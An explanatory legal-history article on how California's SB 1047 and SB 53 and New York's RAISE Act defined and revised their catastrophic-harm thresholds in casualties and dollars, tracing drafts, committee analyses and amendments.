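# How SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act chose their catastrophic-harm figures

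## The three bills and what their harm figures do

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. California passed SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. All three address rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human directing it. Each bill uses a harm figure, a number of people or dollars that sets how large a harm must be before the bill's main duties concern it. SB 1047 used "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. SB 53 uses more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act passed with one hundred people or $1 billion, but New York has since adopted SB 53's formula. Legislators could have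 picked other numbers, and they did not state their reasons for these in the laws.

### What each bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable what the bill called a "critical harm". If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, have outside auditors check their compliance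 every year. The Assembly approved the bill by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024), and the Senate gave final approval a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its use of cost and computing power to decide which models to cover (Newsom, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and in January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", defined as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they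 assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

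The RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, started out much closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. They had to write a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

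Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with a new one, mostly in the words of SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the versions, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The new article drops the ban on risky deployment and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and adds a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its harm figure changed from one hundred people to more than fifty, so accounts from 2025 that give one hundred are out of date.

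| Text | Defined term | People | Money | Coverage threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by a model acting with little supervision | Model trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, as enacted (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
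| RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | At least one frontier model trained, and over $100 million spent in total on training computation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same as SB 53 |

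The wording around the numbers matters nearly as much as the numbers. SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many dead or injured were enough. Its $500 million threshold did not apply to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN weapons), which counted only if they caused mass casualties. However, a catch-all clause for "other grave harms" of comparable severity might have covered a weapon that ruined a port and killed nobody. The later texts count a serious injury the same as a death. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require that the whole harm arise from a single incident, and they exclude losses in the value of company shares, which could otherwise pass $1 billion on a bad day in the stock market.

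### What the figure decides

A bill's coverage threshold, which is based on computing power, training cost or revenue, determines which companies the bill covers. The harm figure plays no part in this. The two are easy to confuse, partly because $500 million was an amount of damage in SB 1047 and is an amount of annual revenue in SB 53.

SB 53 covers a company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do. Suppose the company's testers find a material risk that the model could give expert help with a chemical attack likely to injure 70 people and do modest damage to property. This is a catastrophic risk because 70 is above SB 53's figure of 50, so the company's framework and published assessments have to address it. The RAISE Act as first passed set the figure at 100, so the company could have left the same attack out of its safety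 protocol. A small company below the coverage threshold has none of these duties, even if its model could help kill thousands of people.

The harm figure triggers stricter duties in some versions of the bills than in others. In SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, it helped define when a developer could not release its model, so a lower figure would have widened the ban. In SB 53 and New York's amended law, it determines which risks a large developer must assess, plan for and disclose. It also limits what any frontier developer may claim in public, since both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. When New York lowered its figure from one hundred people to more than fifty, it covered more harms but dropped the ban on release, the strictest duty attached to them.

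The main duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm above the figure, so applying the figure requires a forecast. Such forecasts are too rough for small differences to matter much. A developer can perhaps tell a risk to a few people from a risk to thousands, but hardly a risk to 60 from a risk to 110. For many of the dangers these laws address, the choice between 50 and 100 therefore probably changes little.

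Some duties and penalties do not depend on the harm figure. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes even one death or bodily injury. SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied to any violation that harmed a person or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

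The harm figures are also harder to change than the coverage thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds by regulation, while its $500 million harm figure would have changed only with inflation. New York's new office may recommend changes to any part of the law, but the legislature would have to enact them.

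### How a bill moves in Sacramento and in Albany

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and an outside group that backs it is called a sponsor. The bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then the other. Legislators can amend it at almost any stage, and each round of amendments produces a new dated text. If the second house changes the bill, the first must vote to accept the changes. SB 53 passed the Senate on 28 May 2025 and the Assembly on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but they did not override the veto of SB 1047. They have 60 calendar days to do so, according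 to the California State Assembly's agenda (2024) from just after that veto.

Before a committee hears a bill, its staff publish a committee analysis that explains what the bill would do and comments on it. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, for example, goes through the definitions one at a time. Each analysis describes the bill as it stood at the time, so one that Assembly staff wrote on SB 53 in the summer of 2025 still gives the figure as more than 100 people in the definition of catastrophic risk.

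In New York, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. The two houses take up matching bills. A Fordham Law research guide explains that a letter after a bill's number marks each amended version, so S. 6953-B is the second revision of S. 6953. After both houses pass a bill, legislative leaders have typically agreed to hold it until the governor's office asks for it, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but did not reach Hochul until December, as Berman and Oberfield note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

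Governors use the wait to bargain, and can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill to amend it. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because New York numbers each new law as a chapter of the year's laws. The governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree to it, and the public can read the wording only when a legislator introduces the bill, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from the open-government group Reinvent Albany. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) describes the practice as a second secret negotiation and found that Hochul had used it more than any governor before her. City & State (2025) reported that she opened the RAISE Act talks with a text nearly identical to SB 53. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act after Hochul had signed it,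 whereas California's amended SB 53 before it reached Newsom.

### What the documents can show

The successive versions of each bill are the strongest evidence. They show what a number was, when it changed and what else changed with it, but they rarely include a reason. They are also useful for checking summaries. For example, Cooley's comparison lists a yearly audit and a section protecting whistleblowers as part of the original RAISE Act, but neither is in the version that passed.

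Committee analyses come closer to giving reasons, because staff comment on a bill as well as describe it. An analysis that repeats a figure without comment is evidence only that staff read it. New York's record is thinner. A sponsor's memorandum often accompanies a bill, but the New York State Library's research guide, *Legislative Intent*, warns that many laws have no outside documents explaining their purpose.

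Authors and sponsors can explain a number directly, in interviews, hearings or published commentary. An explanation from the week the number changed is better evidence than one from a year later, when the speaker has a law to defend. A general remark about "catastrophic" harm does not explain why the threshold is 50.

Letters from companies and other interested groups show what they asked legislators for. A request followed by a matching amendment suggests influence, though someone else may have asked for the same thing in private. Governors also issue veto and signing messages. New York has a bill jacket as well, a file of the letters and memoranda the governor receives for and against a bill. The New York State Archives caution that jackets never include the governor's internal memoranda or transcripts of floor debates. An argument over whether the figure should be fifty or one hundred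 would most likely appear in those records.

Earlier laws and policies can show where a figure might have come from, but matching wording is much stronger evidence than matching numbers. The numbers 50, 100 and 1 billion are round, so two drafters could easily choose the same one independently. New York's amended definition follows SB 53 almost word for word, which, together with City & State's report of Hochul's opening proposal, is enough to establish that New York copied it.

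## What the drafts of SB 1047 show

The first and last versions of SB 1047 both used a figure of $500 million. LegiScan lists twelve versions, from the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 to the final text the legislature enrolled for the governor on 3 September. In between, legislators rewrote most of the wording around the figure, including which crimes counted, how much help the model had to give, and whether deaths could count in place of dollars, but they never specified a number of deaths.

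### The first version

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations or performing about as well. It defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability of such a model to enable any of four harms, if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The four harms were:

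- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that leads to mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the first three.

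A "critical harm" was any harm on this list. The drafters measured some of these harms in casualties and others in money. A nerve agent counted if it caused mass casualties, regardless of the financial damage, while a cyberattack had to do $500 million of damage, regardless of how many people died. If a model had helped someone attack a hospital network, and 150 patients had died but the damage had come to only $90 million, the attack would not have met the cyberattack clause, and a regulator would have had to argue that it came under the catch-all at the end of the list. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's alert from two weeks after the bill was introduced, likewise pairs mass casualties with chemical and biological weapons and $500 million with cyberattacks.

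In this version, the figure mattered before training began. A developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its planned model would have a hazardous capability, or would come close to having one after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. If it could, it made what the bill called a positive safety determination and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place and could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

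The wording about coming close made $500 million an inexact cutoff. A model that might help an attacker do $400 million of damage to a power grid would have been below the figure, but its developer would have struggled to argue that it did not come close.

### The definition from February to September

The table below omits the weapons clause because its wording is the same in every text it includes. Where a row covers several dates, it gives the wording as of the last one.

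| Version (2024) | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Conduct by a model acting on its own | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | $500 million of damage, by conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | Other threats of comparable severity |
| 20 March, 8 April, 16 April | Same | Same | Same |
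| 30 April, 16 May, 5 June | Same | $500 million of damage; the conduct must also cause bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property, and be criminal for a human with the "necessary mental state" | Other "grave threats" of comparable severity |
| 20 June, 3 July | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, by conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony" for a human with the required mental state | Other "grave harms" of comparable severity |
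| 19 August, 22 August, 3 September (enrolled) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, where the model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, by conduct under limited human oversight that results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same |

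### Small changes in the spring

Plural Policy, which tracks state legislation, records who formally made each round of amendments up to July. The bill's author made those of 20 March, 16 April, 30 April and 5 June, and committees made those of 8 April, 16 May, 20 June and 3 July. The record shows only the formal procedure, since an author's amendment may contain something an opponent asked for, and committees often agree on their amendments with the author beforehand.

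The March and April amendments did not change the four harms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, lists them as Wiener had introduced them, and the California Legislature's print of 16 April repeats them word for word. The April print did change the exemption that depended on these harms. It replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" that developers could choose whether to seek, whereas the first version had required every developer to make the assessment.

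By 5 June the drafters had lengthened the autonomous-conduct clause. Most crimes depend on what the offender intended or knew, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything, so they asked whether a human who did the same thing with the necessary mental state would have broken the law. They also required the conduct to cause bodily harm, theft of property or harm to property.

The clause now included bodily harm but still required $500 million in damage. If a model operating machinery killed 300 people and did $20 million of damage, the deaths would meet the new bodily harm requirement, but the clause would not cover the event unless the deaths themselves counted as "damage" at some dollar value. The bill did not define "damage" either.

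The 5 June version also changed the comparison in "significantly more difficult to cause". The harm now had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for the exemption. If an exempt model could have helped the attacker just as much, the harm no longer counted. The drafters also added "grave" to the catch-all, which narrowed it a little.

### The June amendments

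The largest changes came next. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, prints the old and proposed wording in a single combined text. The committee approved the amended bill by 8 votes to 0, and the new version appeared two days later.

The committee's most important change to the harm figure was to add "mass casualties or" before the $500 million in both the cyberattack clause and the autonomous-conduct clause. Harm under either clause could then qualify through its victims or its cost. The hospital attack that killed 150 people now came under the cyberattack clause, if 150 deaths counted as mass casualties. The machinery accident that killed 300 could now meet the harm figure too, although the autonomous-conduct clause had a new requirement about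 the type of crime.

The new wording required that the model's conduct be a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it. Previously, any violation of the Penal Code could qualify if the damage was large enough. The change suited killings better than thefts. Suppose a model acting on its own took $5,000 from each of 120,000 bank accounts, for a total of $600 million. The theft would exceed the bill's monetary threshold, but someone would still have to show that it was a serious or violent felony.

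The committee also removed the term "hazardous capability" and rebuilt the bill around "critical harm". Since February, the bill had defined critical harm only by reference to the harms listed under hazardous capability. The new definition included the list itself and covered harms "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a modified copy of one. The word "caused" mattered because the old definition concerned a model's capability "to be used" to enable harm, which fits a person misusing a model better than a model acting by itself.

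This also changed what a developer had to compare with the figure. Under the old wording, the developer assessed what its model could do, including abilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out. The new wording required it to assess the risk that the model would cause or enable a harm of that size. In the same round of amendments, in June, the committee made the $500 million a firmer threshold by abolishing the limited duty exemption, and with it the provision that a model could fail to qualify by coming close to a hazardous capability.

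Finally, the committee replaced the "significantly more difficult" test with an exemption for harms caused or enabled by information that a model outputs, if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible". Its staff thought the old test might excuse stabbings by an autonomous robot, since the robot's maker could have used a knife. That test applied to every kind of harm and depended on what would have happened without the model, whereas the exemption covered only harms from information. A cyberattack carried out by a model itself could therefore no longer be excluded from the definition just because a skilled team of humans could have done the same.

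### The August amendments and the enrolled text

Wiener announced further amendments on 15 August, and the text changed on 19 and 22 August. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, connected the amendments to Anthropic, an AI company. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explains the first set of changes. It covers penalties, audits, whistleblowers, the abolition of a planned state office and much else, but lists no change to the $500 million figure or to "mass casualties".

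The text that the California Legislature enrolled on 3 September keeps the four-part list but requires that a covered model, or a derivative of it, "caused or materially enabled" each harm. The weapons clause is the same as in February. The cyberattack clause applies only if the model conducts the attack, or series of attacks, or provides "precise instructions" for it. General advice on hacking would not be enough. Malicious code that a model writes for a human attacker probably would be, because code is a very precise form of instruction, but a court might have had to decide.

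The autonomous-conduct clause no longer contains the word "autonomously". It now applies when the model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a looser condition because a person could be watching some of the time. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. If a human did the same thing, it would also have to be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or count as soliciting or aiding such a crime. The clause no longer refers to serious or violent felonies, so it clearly covers the $600 million theft again.

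The enrolled definition has three exclusions where the June text had one. The first, for public information, now applies only if "an ordinary person" could reasonably get the information from somewhere other than a covered model. Calvin gives the example of a model that draws on obscure virology papers, as an expert would, to help someone assemble and release a bioweapon. The papers are public, but the harm would count because an ordinary person could not use them that way. A second exclusion covers a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm. The third covers harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

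The phrase "materially enabled" and the third exclusion restored some of what the committee had removed in June. Calvin describes a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer has not materially enabled the harm. This is close to the earlier test of whether the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model, but it now applies to the developer's contribution and no longer defines the capability. An attack that did $2 billion of damage could still fall outside the bill if the model had made little difference to it.

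Two summaries from the same month got the bill's wording wrong. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* includes the new phrase about precise instructions, but for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct it gives only the $500 million figure, omitting the "mass casualties or" that the committee had added in June. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) describes critical harm as mass casualties "and/or" $500 million for every danger on the list, including weapons, although the money figure never applied to weapons. Someone working from either summary could easily conclude that legislators had changed the harm figure when they had not.

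### The figure stayed while other numbers moved

Legislators changed other numbers in the bill. The first version covered models based on computing power and performance. By June a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The committee set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for modified models, and in August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. The June text required outside audits starting in 2028, and the enrolled text moved the start to 2026. The board overseeing the rules grew from five members to nine.

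The figure of "at least" $500 million appears twice in the introduced bill and twice in the enrolled one. It was there before any committee heard the bill, so Wiener and whoever worked with him must have chosen it while drafting. The published versions begin too late to show whether they considered $100 million or $1 billion, and they don't explain why nobody changed the figure later. Perhaps everyone found it acceptable, or perhaps those who wanted a narrower bill thought they could achieve more through words such as "materially" and the training-cost threshold.

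The definition's scope changed between drafts even though the dollar figure did not. It covered the $600 million bank theft in February, may not have covered it in June, and covered it again in September. The $90 million hospital attack was outside the main list at first and was later included because of its victims.

The damage total also depended on which losses the bill allowed to be combined. The cyberattack clause let related incidents count together from the beginning, and the enrolled version refers to a "series of cyberattacks". Ten linked attacks costing $50 million each would therefore have reached the $500 million figure. The autonomous-conduct clause had no rule about combining losses in any of the versions in the table, so the bank theft could count as one loss of $600 million rather than 120,000 small ones.

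The bill also did not explain what "damage" included. A cyberattack that shuts down a regional grid might cost $30 million in repairs and $600 million in lost business. The attack would pass the figure only if damage includes lost business as well as physical repairs. In June the committee changed "damage through cyberattacks" to damage "resulting from" them, which perhaps makes it a little easier to count lost business. But the analysis does not mention the change, and the committee may have made it only for style.

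### "Mass casualties" without a number

The bill contained the phrase "mass casualties" when it was introduced, and after June the phrase appeared in three of the four clauses. The introduced text defines 21 terms, including "person" and "model weight", and the enrolled text defines 15, but neither defines "mass casualties". The April print and the old and new June texts don't define it either.

"Casualties" ordinarily includes the injured as well as the dead, so a court would probably have counted both. The number needed for "mass" casualties is harder to determine. A judge could reasonably have applied the phrase to forty people in a chemical attack, while a developer could reasonably have argued that it required several hundred.

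The surrounding clauses would have offered some guidance on the meaning of "mass casualties." From June, one sentence gave "mass casualties or at least" $500 million in damage as alternative ways to reach the same level of harm. That supports reading the phrase as a number of victims about as serious as half a billion dollars of damage, which suggests a high number but not a particular one. The argument is weaker for the weapons clause, because the drafters never attached a money figure to it and may well have thought that any chemical or biological attack with many victims was serious enough.

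Because the bill banned risky releases, leaving out a casualty figure had a practical advantage. With a threshold of 100 deaths, for example, someone would have had to defend letting a developer release a model likely to help kill 99 people. The disadvantage was that developers knew the exact dollar threshold but had to guess how many casualties would count.

### What the catch-all did to the figure

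Every version of the bill kept the catch-all and its test of comparable severity. The wording changed from "threats" to "grave threats" and then, by June, to "grave harms", so the clause no longer covered mere threats of harm.

The catch-all clause made the $500 million figure a benchmark for harms that the list did not describe. For example, a cyberattack might have done $700 million of damage to a chain of shops. The cyberattack clause would not have applied, because a chain of shops is probably not critical infrastructure. The state's Attorney General could still have argued that a loss above $500 million was a grave harm of comparable severity. But the catch-all also required a grave harm to "public safety and security", and the developer could have replied that shops losing money does not meet that requirement.

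It is less clear whether the catch-all could have lowered the figure itself. Suppose an attack on a water system did $450 million of damage and injured a few people. The catch-all covered "other" harms, and the bill already had a clause for attacks on critical infrastructure with an exact minimum. That minimum would have no purpose if the catch-all also covered attacks that did slightly less damage, even though $450 million is comparable to $500 million in ordinary speech. A court would probably have refused to apply the catch-all to a purely financial loss of this kind, but might have been more willing if an attack combined heavy damage with a dozen deaths. The bill offered no method for adding damage and casualties together. For harms outside the three described kinds, $500 million and "mass casualties" set a rough scale, and a judge would have decided which harms were comparable.

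### Adjusting the $500 million for inflation

The clause tying the dollar amounts to inflation is absent from the introduced text and the 16 April print but appears in the text the Assembly committee considered on 18 June. The committee's staff did not include it among the amendments they explained, so Wiener may already have added it in the weeks before. It remained in the enrolled bill as the last paragraph of the definition of critical harm.

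From 1 January 2026, the clause would have adjusted both $500 million amounts each year by the change in the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers over the most recent year ending on 31 December. The adjusted amounts would have been rounded to the nearest $100. No agency had to announce the new amounts, but anyone could have calculated them from the index, which the state's Department of Industrial Relations publishes.

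If prices rise by a constant rate *r* each year, the figure after *n* adjustments is:

$500 million × (1 + *r*)^*n*

At an assumed 3 percent inflation, the figure is $515 million after the first adjustment, about $530 million after the second, and about $652 million after the ninth (a multiplier of 1.03^9, or about 1.305). If January 2026 counts as the first adjustment, the ninth would have come in January 2034. Nine adjustments give about $598 million at 2 percent inflation and about $712 million at 4 percent.

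The inflation adjustment would have kept the size of the harm roughly constant in real terms. Without it, after nine years of 3 percent inflation, $500 million would have bought only what $383 million did at the start, and the bill would have covered smaller disasters without a vote to change it. "Mass casualties" needed no adjustment. The catch-all would have adjusted automatically, since other harms were measured against the ones with dollar amounts.

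The adjustment clause gives little indication of why the drafters picked $500 million. Almost the same sentence adjusts the training-cost threshold in the definition of a covered model, and rounding half a billion dollars to the nearest hundred looks more like standard drafting than a judgment about this particular figure. The adjustment also does not explain SB 53's higher figure of $1 billion. At 3 percent a year, SB 1047's $500 million would not have passed $1 billion until the twenty-fourth adjustment, in January 2049.

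## What the drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act show

When legislators returned to frontier AI in 2025, they replaced "mass casualties" with a number. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both started with thresholds of about 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Both states later lowered the casualty figure to more than 50 and kept the damage figure. California did this through a committee amendment in July 2025, and New York did it in March 2026 by adopting California's final definition.

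### SB 53 as a whistleblower bill

Wiener amended SB 53 on 27 February 2025, seven weeks after introducing it. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces the amended text, a short bill that planned a public computing cluster for researchers and protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies. A developer could not punish an employee for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities that its activities posed a "critical risk", or that it had misled people about how it managed such a risk.

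The bill defined critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of "damage to rights in money or property". The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- someone creates and releases a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack takes place;
- a model, with limited human intervention, does something that would be a crime for a human, if the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
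- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

At this stage the harm figure only decided which warnings the bill protected. Suppose an engineer had good reason to think a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would injure about 80 people. Her warning would not have concerned a critical risk, so she would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may not have been illegal. Or she might have known only that the model gave alarmingly good answers about nerve agents, and had no idea how many people an attack would hurt.

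The February text shows signs that its drafters worked from SB 1047. Its definition of an employee mentions "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", terms that SB 1047 defined and SB 53 did not. The clause on crimes follows the final version of SB 1047 closely. The drafters probably also saw SB 1047's harm figures, and they changed both.

The money figure doubled, from at least $500 million in SB 1047 to more than $1 billion. It is impossible to tell whether the casualty threshold rose or fell, because SB 1047 never put a number on "mass casualties."

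SB 53 also applied both figures to every danger on its list, so a biological weapon that ruined $2 billion of crops and hurt nobody could now qualify because of the financial damage alone. The bill dropped SB 1047's catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, which made the new figures strict cutoffs. A cyberattack that did $980 million of damage and seriously injured 90 people was outside the definition, and no other clause covered it.

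The 27 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeats the definition unchanged. That day's amendments dealt with the computing cluster, for example by dissolving its planning group once the group had reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) still described a bill about whistleblowers and "critical risks" in preparation for its 8 April hearing. The Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May with no votes against.

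### The July text and the change to 50

By 8 July the bill required large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the new definition in its analysis for its hearing on 16 July. "Catastrophic risk" had replaced "critical risk", but the figures were still more than 100 people and more than $1 billion.

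By July, the wording around the figures had changed, which affected the harms they covered. The February text required the developer's activities to "result in" the harm, but now they only had to "materially contribute to" it, which is easier to satisfy when a human attacker is the main cause. Deaths or damage could now count together only if they arose from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", a limit missing from the February and March texts. The incident also had to involve a "dangerous capability", a new term for a revised list of the four dangers. The weapons clause, for example, now covered expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon.

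MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a guide to the July bill, gives this version's figure of more than 100 people. Amendments that Wiener agreed to soon lowered the figure to more than 50. The committee's analysis ends with the text of those amendments, printing deleted and inserted words together. In plain text, the definition of catastrophic risk therefore reads "more than 100 50 people", where 100 is the deleted number and 50 is its replacement.

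LegiScan records that the committee approved the amended bill on 16 July 2025 and that the Assembly amended the text on 17 July. California therefore lowered its figure from 100 to 50 that day, about seven weeks before the large rewrite in September.

A later document supports that order of events. Assembly staff write a floor analysis of a bill before the full Assembly votes on it. The one for the 2 September text, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), describes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The July committee analysis contains the same sentence with 100 in place of 50. Much of the surrounding passage is also carried over, including a statement that the bill does not specify its penalties, so someone must have corrected the number.

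Both versions of that sentence summarize the definition loosely. They mention only deaths, but the definition has counted serious injuries equally since February. Anyone relying on them would think an attack with 10 deaths and 60 serious injuries was far below the figure, when the attack exceeds it.

The July amendment also changed the money clause from "damage to rights in money or property" to damage to, or loss of, property, and added a definition that said property could be "tangible or intangible". Theft fits the new wording more naturally, since a thief who empties a bank account does not damage anything. Stolen software or trade secrets could count as well. Lost income is harder to place under either wording, because a hospital that cancels operations for a month loses money it had not yet received.

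The same amendments made the bill stricter in other ways, adding yearly outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that posed an imminent danger to life. However, one amendment loosened the bill by restricting its main duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The lower count fits the generally stricter package because it brought more harms within the definition, although the revenue test meant that fewer companies had to plan for them.

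For a few weeks, the harm figure was also part of the proposed penalties. The July amendments set out tiers of fines, with higher ones for violations that created a danger of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk. The figure of 50 would have made little difference, because endangering one person was enough for a higher fine. The $1 billion figure could have mattered for a violation that threatened only property. The enacted law sets a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

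### The September rewrite

The Assembly amended SB 53 again on 2 and 5 September. At a hearing on 11 September, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned because the Assembly had "substantially amended" it on the floor since July, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's analysis for that hearing (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes, nearly all of which narrowed the bill. The amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

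The rewrite kept the figure of more than 50 people. Restoring 100 would have narrowed the bill further by changing one word. Either nobody with influence over the rewrite asked for it, or someone did and Wiener refused. But the wording around the figure changed a good deal, and several of those changes reduce what it covers.

The drafters deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", so the whole harm must now come from a single incident. Suppose a model running without supervision attacks three hospitals over two months and seriously injures 40 people each time. Under the text of 8 July, the attacks could have counted as one course of conduct with 120 victims, which is more than the 100 in that draft. Under the enacted law, each attack is probably a separate incident with 40 victims, too few to reach the figure even though it is lower than the draft's.

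SB 53 does not define "incident," so it is unclear whether the three attacks would count as one. If they all used a single piece of malicious code that the model had planted in advance, a regulator could argue that they were one incident with delayed effects. That argument would be much weaker if the model broke into each hospital separately.

The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, excludes any fall in the value of equity from the damage total. The committee's September summary lists this rule among the bill's exemptions, next to the one for lawful federal government activity, which makes it sound broader than it is. The rest of the harm from an incident still counts. An attack that destroys $900 million of equipment and lowers the owner's market value by $400 million counts as $900 million in damage, which is below the $1 billion threshold. If the equipment were worth $1.1 billion, the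 attack would qualify whatever happened to the share price.

In the July text, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The clause would not cover a criminal who used a model to write malicious code and then directed the attack himself, even if the attack injured 500 people. For cyberattacks, this change probably matters more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 people.

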